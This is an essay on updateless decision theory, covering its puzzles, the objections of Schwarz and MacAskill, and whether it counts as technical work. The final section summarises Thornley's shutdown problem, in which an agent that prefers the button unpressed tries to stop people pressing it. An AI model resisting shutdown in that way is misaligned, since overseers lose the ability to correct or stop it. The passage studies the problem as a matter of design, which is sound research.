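If Alice shows only one kind of card, Bob can infer the other kind from her silence. More generally, Bob's estimates p must average 0.5, because half the cards are high. The average of p² is 0.25 plus the variance of p, so anything Bob learns from her behaviour costs Alice money on average.

Suppose they play only once and Alice draws a low card. She loses nothing if she shows it and 25 cents if she hides it, so if she updates on the card, she shows it. But Bob knows that she reasons this way, so she would have lost a dollar with a high card. A UDT agent hides the low card. Demski and Garrabrant consider the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, since Alice gives up 25 cents with a low card to save 75 cents with a high one.

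The game is a good answer to the complaint that being updateless helps only against impossible beings, because all it needs is a shrewd opponent. But he does have to be shrewd. Suppose Bob sees through Alice with probability k, and otherwise assumes that she never shows her cards. Showing only low cards then costs her

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (k × 1 + (1 − k) × 0.25) = 0.125 + 0.375k

which is more than 0.25 only if k exceeds 1/3. Against a less perceptive Bob, a UDT agent would show its low cards too.

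### Agents that would rewrite themselves

Defenders of UDT also argue that a good decision theory should not recommend its own replacement. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would rewrite its decision rule if it could, but it would not adopt UDT. Its new rule, known on LessWrong as "Son of CDT", takes account only of correlations that arise after the rewrite, because the rewrite cannot affect the past. Suppose a woman adopts this rule on her twentieth birthday and later takes part in a vote where like-minded people gain by acting together. She will consider her similarity to friends who influenced her at 21, but not to the people she grew up with. Her birthday has no bearing on how alike they are now, so defenders of UDT regard Son of CDT as an uglier version of their own theory that also gets worse results.

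A causal theorist can accept all this and still think CDT is the correct account of rational choice. Moral philosophers often allow that a theory may be true even if following it directly does harm. A utilitarian who calculates the total wellbeing produced by every act may do less good than someone who keeps promises out of habit, but few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism.

UDT has its own problem, which is that it sometimes requires an act that the agent knows will make things worse. Counterfactual mugging shows that no theory can avoid both problems. An agent whose theory recommends paying knowingly loses $100, while an agent whose theory recommends refusing has a reason to change its rule before the toss if it learns of the game early enough. The argument from self-modification therefore supports UDT only for someone who would rather accept the loss than have a reason to change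 the rule.

It is also not true that every agent would want to become updateless. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, describes a population made up mostly of agents that use UDT or Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, with a few CDT agents among them. Nobody knows which agents use CDT, and chance pairs them for a single prisoner's dilemma. Take two UDT agents and one CDT agent, with the payoffs from Hofstadter's experiment: $3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. A UDT agent is equally likely to meet the other UDT agent or the CDT agent. If its choice settles what the other UDT agent does, its options are worth

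Cooperate: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.50

Defect: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.00

Both UDT agents cooperate, so the CDT agent gets $5 from whichever one it meets. If it switched to UDT, all three would cooperate and it would get only $3.

One reader thought that the CDT agent was benefiting from being in the smaller group. Dai pointed out that a single UDT agent among two CDT agents does no better than they do. He concluded that the example removes a major argument for UDT. A narrower argument remains, because the UDT agents have no reason to change either. If one of them switched to CDT, the other would do the same by the same reasoning, and each would get $1 instead of an average of $1.50.

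Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, replied that no decision theory can do best against every opponent. In a game of Chicken, any sensible agent swerves to avoid a rock with "straight" written on it. Two copies of an ideal agent would choose a symmetrical solution, such as using a shared coin to decide who swerves. The rock therefore does better against the ideal agent than a second ideal agent would. Dai did not find this equally puzzling, because a rock has no decision theory. The example does show that coming out ahead of an opponent is a poor test of rationality, whichever side of the debate uses it.

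### What counts as a decision problem

In February 2026 Demski tried to support UDT with an account of what decision problems are. Many theorists treat a decision problem as one person's beliefs, preferences and available acts at a particular moment, and ask what advice to give that person. Demski calls such a moment a decision point. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes an agent's whole decision procedure as input and returns what happened and the resulting utility. The function may run the procedure at several decision points but cannot read its code.

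This lets Demski ask whether a particular agent could be in a particular problem. Any procedure can be put in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but not every procedure fits the smoking lesion, a medical problem with the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case. In that problem, smokers are more likely to get cancer because the same lesion causes both the habit and the disease. CDT agents would all smoke, so the statistics could not hold among them. A CDT agent that knows its own rule must either disbelieve the statistics or deny that they apply to it. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what would really happen, and he thinks it unfair to blame a procedure for acting badly on false information.

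His argument for UDT relies on several premises:

- Theorists should judge a decision procedure by its average utility over the whole problem, not by its result at one decision point.
- The beliefs that the problem supplies must be calibrated.
- A calibrated problem may still include a predictor who considers what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs.
- The decisions of a single agent serve a common purpose, so good advice will not set them against each other.

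Given the first three, UDT selects the best policy for the problem, as long as the agent's prior matches the problem's probabilities. The premise about predictors is the most open to dispute. Demski describes a stricter kind of calibration, under which an agent that seems to see a full box has to allow that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination. An updating agent can then often choose well, like the agent in counterfactual mugging that suspects it may be Omega's copy. Demski prefers the looser kind because it seems to cover more problems, but he admits that the two may be equally general, in which case he would lose his reason for choosing the kind that favours UDT.

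He supports the premise about a common purpose with examples from nature. A shark's skin helps it glide, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and in general the parts of an animal don't work against one another. A decision theory that leads an agent to undo its own earlier commitments lacks this unity. But Demski allows that an agent might want utility only in the real world, whichever world that is. Such an agent may refuse to pay Omega, because the result of the toss also determines what it cares about. The argument is therefore strongest for agents whose aims don't depend on which possibility is actual, and those agents already have a reason to care about the heads branch.

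Demski also concedes that CDT and EDT need less information than UDT. They work from the agent's present beliefs, whereas UDT also needs a prior, and a badly chosen prior can lead to bad recommendations.

### Paying to avoid blackmail

A UDT agent that pays Omega knows that it will never receive the $10,000. Schwarz objects to the same feature of FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, with a blackmail example. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin you, and a single payment of $1 will keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz answers that this is irrelevant to someone who has already received one.

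UDT gives the same advice as FDT here only if the predictor is remarkably reliable. Let e be the probability that she forecasts wrongly, and suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. She makes a threat only if she expects payment. The expected costs are

Policy of paying: (1 − e) × 1

Policy of refusing: e × 1,000,000

Refusing is better only if the predictor's error rate, e, is less than about one in a million. At 99% accuracy, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs 99 cents, so a UDT agent pays. The theory is therefore less reckless than the example suggests, but this does not answer Schwarz's objection, because he specified a predictor accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

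Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents fare better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they are threatened. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this, but he thinks the engineer is answering a different question from the person deciding whether to pay. In a comment added in 2019, he proposed comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to be in them. CDT generally does better by that test, though he admitted he could not prove it was the right test. A defender of UDT will object that the test gives full weight to situations that UDT agents almost never encounter.

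Even the engineer may not need FDT. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose Twinky follows CDT but cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, their total sentence is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way, so Twinky has no reason to confess. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours, though he accepts that they would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They would also refuse to pay Omega, unless they cared about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. An agent that cared about this would already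 have the preferences that Dai built into UDT.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a better life. UDT makes the same recommendation as FDT if M represents the two men's choices as outputs of one function and the man's utility function assigns high enough utility to his own existence. A defender can consistently say that the policy is what allows such men to exist, but the man already exists when he decides.

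### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill gives a case with higher stakes, which he calls Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her choice. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise put nothing there. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

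CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left in the full knowledge of what will happen. Let D be the amount, in dollars, that the woman would give up to avoid burning to death. Judged by the prior, the expected costs of her possible responses to seeing the bomb are

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Take Right: about 100

Taking Left is the cheaper policy if D is below $10²⁶. A UDT agent that considers death worse than losing that much, or infinitely bad, takes Right.

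The recommendation also depends on what the simulated woman sees, which, as a commenter noted, MacAskill does not specify. If she sees an empty box on the left, the forecast depends on what she does when that box is empty. A woman whose policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb will then almost always find Left empty, and if the predictor errs, she pays $100 and lives. The case therefore counts against UDT only if the simulated woman also sees the bomb.

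In that version, the objection applies fully to UDT. MacAskill bases it on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent with no uncertainty about its situation or the results of its acts should choose the act with the highest utility. UDT also violates this principle in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that is certain the coin landed tails pays $100 and gets nothing in return.

Demski replied that the decision is optimal by the probabilities MacAskill used to describe the case. In his view, anyone who poses a decision problem should explain how agents come to be in it, and then judge them over all the cases this process produces. A woman whose policy is to take Left nearly always finds the box empty and saves $100. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to losing a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in your favour and then saying it was irrational to accept. But unlike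 the gambler, who can no longer withdraw his bet, the woman can still take the other box. Demski's reply is a strong defence of the policy, but it gives her a reason to carry it out only if she already accepts that she should act on her prior.

MacAskill's remaining objections are mostly about the shared function. A predictor might rely on nationality if Scots tended to take one box and English people tended to take both. Since she would not be running an algorithm like the agent's, FDT would apparently treat her forecast as merely correlated with the agent's choice and recommend taking both boxes, even though FDT was developed partly because taking one box seemed appealing. MacAskill also imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two machines compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning in that country, and different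 functions otherwise. He concludes that the algorithm a physical object runs depends on how someone chooses to interpret it.

These objections don't affect an updateless form of EDT, which can use any correlation and never has to decide whether two machines compute the same thing. They affect UDT as Dai intended it, though less directly than they affect FDT. Dai's agent reasons about world programs, and whether two parts of a program always return the same output is a definite mathematical question. But the calculator problem returns when someone has to choose the program that represents the physical world.

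### Values that refer to oneself

The first doubt Dai listed in 2023 concerned indexical values, such as a woman's concern for herself rather than for an exact copy of her. Humans seem to have such values, but UDT cannot represent them, so the choices it recommends may not suit humans.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay uses this point to construct a version of Bomb that they think does work against UDT, at least for humans. Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb, so a woman looking at the bomb cannot tell whether she is real. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because she will burn if she is real and takes Left. If she is a simulation, she has nothing to gain or lose, since the simulation ends once she has chosen. This reasoning is incompatible with UDT, which requires an agent to be "altruistic to its copies", as the commenter puts it, so she must care about what happens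 to the real woman even if she is the simulation. The commenter adds that this matters less for an AI, because its designers have no obvious reason to make it selfish.

Kosoy thinks that a rational agent would overcome such values. She compares copies who disagree to a person whose present and future selves disagree because of impatience, and argues that the copies should negotiate and become a single coherent agent. She says it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. That is true before the copying, when the person does not know which copy she will be. Afterwards, a copy will accept this advice only if she already gives authority to her earlier point of view, and whether she should is what the dispute over UDT is about.

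Dai also doubts UDT because it lacks an account of logical counterfactuals, risks commitment races, and is hard to apply to humans, who can't read their own source code. He worries too that it turns questions about which observer one is into questions of preference without explaining where the preferences come from. UDT looked at first like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but by 2023 Dai was no longer sure it was on the right track. Kosoy disagreed, and thought later work had supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, though not the attempts to formalise it.

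### Whether the two sides disagree

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who co-wrote the work on cooperation between programs, believes that much of the dispute between the two camps is about language and which questions are interesting, rather than about what is true. He expects most causal theorists to agree that, if they could stop doing what their theory calls right, they should do so and become a different kind of agent.

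MacAskill makes a related distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill regards CDT as a criterion for judging acts, and thinks the case for FDT is mostly about which procedure an agent should run. He prefers to apply the causal standard to both acts and procedures, a view he calls global CDT. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the kind of person who cooperates.

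This explains much of why the two sides misunderstand each other. Some people who favour CDT say they would not build an AI that always acts on it, and their position is consistent. But the woman facing the bomb still has to take one box. Global CDT may imply both that she ought to have become a person who takes Left and that she ought to take Right, while UDT implies that she ought to take Left. Demski rejects the division of labour for a similar reason. He thinks an agent is a collection of related decisions, so a theory that evaluates them separately leaves out what makes them the decisions of one agent.

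The proposal to treat updateless theories as accounts of commitment keeps the division but is meant to make the advice easier to accept. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing. The proposal generalises this into a single commitment, made now, to do in every future situation whatever it would have been best to have committed to. An agent who keeps this commitment will act much as UDT recommends, and nobody has to call it rational to burn to death. As in resolute choice, the agent acts on a plan it would not choose afresh, but here the plan covers situations it has never considered.

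The argument for making this commitment is weaker than it looks. A CDT agent will not commit itself once Omega has examined it, so a causal theorist's commitment should exclude predictions that somebody has already made. The resulting decision theory is Son of CDT. According to the proposal, nobody has yet predicted human beings closely enough for this exception to matter. That is plausible for people, but not for Dai's agent, whose source code others might study before it first runs.

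Whether a person could keep such a commitment with a live bomb in front of her is a question for psychology. The proposal also offers little guidance to someone who never made the commitment and meets Omega after the coin has landed. Under UDT, that person should pay too. Reading UDT as a commitment gives people a good reason to become updateless before they meet a predictor, but it does not show that an agent who did not would be irrational to keep the $100.

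## The argument that the theory is technical work

People who disagree about whether it is rational to pay Omega can still agree on what UDT1.1 returns for a given prior, utility function and mathematical intuition module, M. This is the simplest reason to call UDT technical work. Nobody appears to have published the full argument for that classification, so the version below is a reconstruction from what Dai, his readers and later researchers wrote. It has four premises:

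1. UDT has defined inputs and outputs.
2. People other than its inventor can find errors in it.
3. Researchers can prove theorems about its formal versions.
4. Much of its philosophy was already available in 2009, so the new part was the algorithm.

If these claims are true, Dai's contribution was technical whether or not UDT is the right theory of rational choice, just as a chess program that loses is still a piece of computer science.

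### Standards for technical work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, describes progress as movement along a spectrum in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. The main example is causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without running an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

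In the same post, MIRI says that Hofstadter's superrationality seems to have become mathematics "for the most part", with a little engineering too. This refers to work on cooperation between programs, which is close to UDT. But MIRI also warns that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave something out. For example, some sophisticated thinkers believed that Solomonoff's theory had completely solved the problem of learning from experience, but it turned out to have subtle gaps.

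In *Executable philosophy*, Yudkowsky asks that philosophical analysis be "effective" in Turing's sense, so that its terms are useful in writing programs. He applies this standard to subjects that people usually class as philosophy, so by his standard a work can have a philosophical subject and also be good enough for a programmer.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks for a formal process that takes a description of any problem and identifies the best available decision. Nobody could run such a process, but Soares and Fallenstein think that writing it down would show a full understanding of decision-making. They doubt that people who can't do this are ready to design practical shortcuts. They also doubt that testing can replace theory, and cite a genetic algorithm that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. The algorithm would have evolved an oscillating circuit in a simulation, but on real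 hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

UDT meets these standards to different degrees, depending on the version:

| Standard | Dai's formula | Modal UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Precise enough to calculate with | Only after someone supplies M | Yes, for problems in provability logic |
| Useful in writing programs | As an outline | Yes, in Fallenstein and Soares's Haskell program |
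| Identifies the best decision in every problem | No, because M is undefined | No, because some fair problem defeats each version |

### Inputs, outputs and the missing module

Dai's program S receives one string of bits and returns another. McAllister found Dai's descriptions mathematically rigorous and used them to write a definition of a UDT agent that leaves out all motivation and justification. A critic who rejects every reason Dai gave for the theory can still use this definition to check what the agent would do.

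The philosopher Hilary Greaves, by contrast, said in an interview that it was unclear whether timeless, updateless and functional decision theory were genuine competitors to the standard theories or only intriguing ideas that could one day lead to one. When Kollin quoted her on LessWrong, Dai conceded that he and others had not found a rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems. He called UDT a relatively promising direction to explore rather than a good decision theory. McAllister and Greaves can both be right, because his definition is exact about everything except M, and most of the open problems are about M.

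One reply is that programmers often leave part of an algorithm for someone else to supply. A general sorting program is considered complete even though the user has to provide the function that compares two items. But that function has to be consistent, so that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Given that, one can prove that the program returns a sorted list. McAllister's definition requires only that the values of M are never negative and add up to one, which is too little to prove anything comparable about the agent's choices.

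A modest further requirement on M produces definite recommendations. When S considers returning Y on input X, M must evaluate each world program as if every call to S on X returns Y and the rest of the program runs as written. S then takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's code, and pays in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running S on "heads". But the requirement doesn't determine what S does when the predictor uses a rewritten version of the agent's code, because the world program may then contain only one call to S, or none.

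Defenders can also point out that the older theories have gaps. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls CDT underspecified because it needs a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single node. An accurate description of a computer would contain transistors but no such node. A designer could draw a simplified diagram that includes the node, but it could leave out an effect that matters, such as the machine overheating because some choices take more computation than others.

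This reply shows that CDT, like UDT, depends on a model that someone else has to supply, but UDT's model is harder to supply. A CDT agent considers what would happen if it did something possible, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* Schwarz notes that people understand such suppositions fairly well. He knows of no good model for supposing something mathematically impossible. An agent that makes such a supposition presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. Its beliefs then break the ordinary laws of probability, under which anything that follows from a certainty is also certain.

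McAllister's definition avoids an outright contradiction because M assigns probabilities only to combinations of execution histories, not to the axioms. An M that worked out these probabilities by reasoning about mathematics would still face Schwarz's problem. Dai defined the inputs and outputs of his algorithm, but the definition is therefore enough to derive a choice only when the dependence between the agent and its world is easy to see or stipulated.

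### An algorithm that nobody can run

Dai's program compares every possible output, and UDT1.1 compares every possible policy, which no computer could do for an agent of realistic size. That alone is a weak objection, because computer scientists accept many idealised algorithms. Perfect play in chess, for example, is defined exactly as following every line of play to its end and then working backwards to the best move. No machine can finish that search, so chess programs examine part of it and estimate the rest.

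The estimates can improve a great deal while the ideal remains out of reach. A commenter on Dai's essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* recalled that the Deep Blue machines that played Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997 evaluated 100 to 200 million positions per second, while the program that beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 evaluated about 8 million. The later program needed to search less than a tenth as many positions because it evaluated each one better.

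Dai's exhaustive search is a reasonable idealisation of the same kind, and *UDT1.01* describes itself as an attempt at "porting" the theory to agents with limited computing power. But the rules of chess determine the result at the end of every line of play, and Solomonoff's formula gives every prediction a definite probability, even though no computer can calculate it exactly. A programmer can ask how far an approximation is from these values, but there is no agreed value for M to compare an approximation with.

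The proof-searching versions of UDT define every step of the algorithm, although they need a halting oracle, which no one can build. The objection that nobody can run UDT therefore fails against them. The objection that Dai left M unspecified does count against his original formula, and would even if computing power were unlimited.

### Errors that other people can find

Dai himself found the best-known fault in UDT, which he corrected in UDT1.1, so it is weaker evidence for the premise than the problems other people found. Fallenstein noticed the danger of spurious proofs, and Slepnev described the case in which the agent simulates the predictor.

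In another exchange, a reader of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* questioned its account of the game in which a human writes 9 and a UDT agent settles for 1. The reader argued that a UDT agent would see that it does better to be the kind of agent that nobody can bully. One of the paper's two authors replied that the proof-based agent would give in, because this follows from its definition. The author said that everyone wants an algorithm that reasons as the reader did, but the hard part is writing one down. If the theory had been defined less precisely, its supporters could have chosen the answer they had hoped for.

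But philosophers also find exact counterexamples to each other's theories. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* contains one against EDT. An investor that follows EDT thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher learns whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the investor would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. He explains all this in the message.

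Once the message arrives, paying means that there is no scandal and the loss is $100 million. Refusing means that there is a scandal and the loss is $150 million. The EDT agent pays. But the expected losses of the two policies, in millions of dollars, are

Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

This counterexample to evidential decision theory is as precise as Dai's problem of the two copies, and that theory is a standard philosophical one. So being open to exact counterexamples can't distinguish technical work from philosophy.

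The counterexamples still show different things. UDT1 was supposed to find outputs that do well by its own utility function and prior, but in the problem of the copies it missed an available $10. Dai could treat this as a bug, because the program had failed at its own task. The investor's payment is a mistake only if one judges the investor by its policy. An evidential theorist can answer that the agent has to choose after reading the message, and that paying is then the better news.

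Some faults in UDT are harder to define precisely. In an early discussion with Nesov and Yudkowsky, Dai considered a prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents, one of which moves after seeing the other's choice. A UDT agent that moves second might be able to simulate the first player completely. Knowing the first player's choice by calculation would remove the correlation between their choices, as it does when an agent simulates its predictor. The second player would therefore defect, and the first player would expect this and defect too.

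Dai said this might or might not happen under his theory, depending on M, and added the case to his unsolved problems. Someone who thinks mutual defection is the wrong result can't say whether the rule or a particular M is to blame. Others can find errors in UDT, but a version can decisively fail a test like this one only if it specifies M or at least restricts it.

A test also requires some agreement about which problems are fair. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines a class of fair problems for updateless theories, in which the payoff may depend only on what the agent would do after each possible observation, including those it never makes. For theories that update, the corresponding class allows the payoff to depend only on what the agent does after the observations it actually receives. Arbital's class excludes Schwarz's example of someone who punishes agents for using functional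 decision theory, regardless of how they behave. Excluding such cases is sensible when measuring an algorithm, but an engineer who expected to meet such a person would have reason to ignore that restriction.

### Theorems and exact philosophy

Researchers have proved results about versions of UDT that search for proofs, including the optimality theorem for modal UDT. But those versions replace Dai's probabilities with provability, so the theorems don't show that his formula works. They are better evidence that his idea led to technical work than that his 2009 post contained such work.

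A more serious objection is that philosophers also have exact theories with theorems. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions, they match the ranking produced by some set of probabilities and utilities. One condition is roughly that if you prefer one act to another whether or not it rains, you should prefer it before you know the weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a different theory in 1965, in which the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Meacham's cohesive decision theory also specifies exactly which strategy an agent should follow. All three are standard subjects in philosophy.

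Results like Savage's are called representation theorems. Schwarz would like to see one for functional decision theory, but considers it optional. He doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which supports CDT, can easily be adapted to their theory. Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's beliefs still obey the laws of probability after it makes a supposition, and that an act is certain to happen on the supposition that the agent performs it. The second assumption fails in the blackmail case, because supposing that functional decision theory recommends refusing makes it likely that no threat is ever sent, and then the agent never refuses anything. Some of the philosophers' work is therefore more rigorous, judged by its theorems, than functional decision theory, the theory closest to UDT.

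Defenders of the technical classification could reply that Savage's theory belongs to statistics and economics as much as to philosophy. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, statisticians also use CDT, under the name "potential outcomes", and many AI systems use it implicitly in decision networks. This reply is correct, but it weakens the argument, because if a theory can belong to both fields, showing that UDT is technical does not show that it isn't philosophical.

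UDT does resemble a program more than Savage's theory does. Savage starts with preferences and shows that some probabilities and utilities would account for them, but he does not describe a procedure that produces the preferences. Dai starts with weights on world programs and a utility function, and describes how to calculate an output from them. This difference in form concerns what each theory is for rather than how exact it is.

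### What was new in 2009

The fourth premise concerns what remains of UDT without the ideas that others had already published. Philosophers had proposed keeping to plans and choosing as though one's act settled what similar agents do. Dai combined these ideas in the specification of a program, so the specification seems to be his contribution.

By 2009, programmers had long known how to calculate an expected utility, search a list for the highest one and treat one program as a subroutine of another. The only part of UDT that was not familiar computer science is the claim that an observation should identify which output the agent is choosing without changing the weights on the possible worlds. Dai's algorithm gives this claim an exact form, but it is also a claim about how to choose.

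The people involved did not all regard the algorithm as the main advance. Nesov had contributed counterfactual mugging and the principle behind it, but no program. Yudkowsky at first called the proposal "Dai's decision theory", but later told Nesov that he had changed the name to "Nesov-Dai" because he and Dai both seemed to think Nesov's idea was the important one. Arbital also credits both Nesov and Dai with inventing updateless theories.

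Nesov himself called UDT "rather vacuous" in the same 2009 discussion. He described it as the choice of a whole strategy, which maps an agent's states of knowledge to actions. He said it was reflectively consistent more or less by definition, but that one could learn little from it about the structure of an agent's preferences or how to choose the strategy.

One can make his point exact. For any policy, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to every combination of histories in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to all others. If the agent has this utility function and M assumes that the agent's calls return what the policy specifies, UDT1.1 will recommend the policy. The principle by itself therefore rules out no pattern of behaviour. But much the same is true of maximising expected utility in general, which rules out nothing until someone specifies the agent's probabilities and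 utilities.

Once those are fixed, UDT does rule out some choices. With a fair coin, a reliable predictor and an agent that values dollars equally in both worlds, it rules out refusing to pay Omega, while CDT and EDT rule out paying. *Updateless Decision Theory* admits that the definition "may seem trivial" and responds with a similar contrast, in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount. If Alice follows CDT, she lets it go, because the theft has already happened and revenge would leave her worse off. If she follows UDT, she considers whether a policy of carrying out such threats would have been better for her overall, counting the thefts it would have deterred.

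Yudkowsky answered Nesov that Dai's version was more than the bare principle because it makes each decision locally, without having to fix a strategy once and for all from a privileged position. Nesov replied that he also understood UDT as local calculations that have to coordinate on the best overall result. UDT1 turned out not to guarantee this coordination, and UDT1.1 achieves it by comparing whole strategies, as in Nesov's description. The algorithm's main addition to the principle is to show how an observation, a policy and a world program fit together. It adds least to determining the agent's preferences and what depends on its choice, which is where Nesov wanted more.

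### How people have classed it

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, compiled an index of original research on LessWrong. He listed both of Dai's UDT posts under "Decision theory / AI architectures / mathematical logic". He put another of Dai's ideas, a method for reasoning about one's place among many observers, under the less technical heading "General philosophy", along with work on free will and consciousness.

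But he also put Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* under that heading, and it contains a thought experiment and no algorithm. The heading seems to describe a work's subject rather than how exact it is. Decision theory is also a branch of philosophy, so appearing under that heading is only weak evidence that the theory is technical.

The author who answered the reader about the number game wrote that most people agree on the philosophy of how an ideal agent should act, and that the difficult part is "turning the philosophy into math". That supports the technical classification but overstates the agreement, since Schwarz and MacAskill reject the philosophy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains in a footnote that the goal is a procedure that reliably identifies the best action, and that calling it "decision theory" is secondary. The paper began as a technical report, and a conference on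 artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter version in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, present functional decision theory as a normative theory and offer philosophical justifications for it.

Dai has tended to call the subject philosophy. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* he argues that humans have made real philosophical progress, and his main example is probability and decision theory. He traces it from studies of gambling through Bayesian updating to the recent discovery that maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating is probably wrong or incomplete. He doesn't name UDT there, but he had proposed it the year before for the cases in which updating seems to go wrong. He adds that a machine built to maximise expected utility by updating could never discover this problem with updating, which he treats as a limit on its ability to do philosophy.

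By 2023 Dai saw the value of UDT mainly in the questions it had raised. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that MIRI may have been wrong to present functional decision theory as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought makes decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realised. Dai's opinion as the inventor of UDT does not settle how to classify it, but it counts against the idea that the philosophy was finished before he started.

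A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* explained such disputes by saying that when a philosophical question gets a definitive answer, people stop calling it philosophy and start calling it mathematics or science. On this view, the parts of UDT with theorems no longer count as philosophy, but the question of what M should be still does. Another commenter was more suspicious of the labels, saying that people who admire philosophy claim past successes for it, while people who doubt its value deny that anyone who did something useful could have been doing philosophy.

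### Three questions about the same theory

The classification also depends on what someone wants UDT to do. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, divides decision theory into three branches. Descriptive decision theory studies how actual agents behave, and normative decision theory studies how rational agents behave. Constructive decision theory asks how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. (*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) uses the name for something else, a method of building a theory's states and outcomes from the language in which a person describes the world.)

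Kollin applied Thornley's distinction to updatelessness and expected the answers to differ:

| Branch | Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Will some agents, such as advanced AI systems, commit to being updateless? | Observation and prediction |
| Normative | Is it rational to be updateless? | Philosophical argument |
| Constructive | Should people build an updateless AI, and how? | Goals for the system, proofs and engineering |

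Dai himself answers differently for people and for AIs. He told Kollin that he found whether to pay Omega an interesting puzzle and had no definitive answer, but that he was more certain people should build AIs that pay. Part of the reason is that humans seem to have indexical values, which UDT can't represent, whereas he thinks such values are probably irrelevant or undesirable in an AI. UDT can therefore be a promising design for an AI even if it is doubtful as a theory of human rationality.

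Even the normative branch has more than one purpose. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Bermúdez, distinguishes theories that help an agent reason about what to choose from theories that help others assess the choice. Dai wrote UDT for the first purpose, since he was asking what program an AI should run. Most of Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections concern the second.

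Thornley's own example of good constructive work concerns the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that pursues its goals competently but shuts down when someone presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the pressing. He calls it an engineering problem more than a philosophical one. He proves, roughly, that under certain conditions an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. A designer can then ask of each condition whether training could produce a useful agent that violates it, and whether that would help. Thornley (2025) describes the approach as borrowing from philosophy and economics "to do AI engineering".

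Thornley does not discuss UDT in these terms, but UDT fits part of the pattern. Dai removed a condition that the older theories share, that acts are ranked by the posterior, and there are some proofs about the resulting agents. Thornley also expects a solution to the shutdown problem to include a method for training agents to meet the right conditions, but Dai's specification includes no such method.

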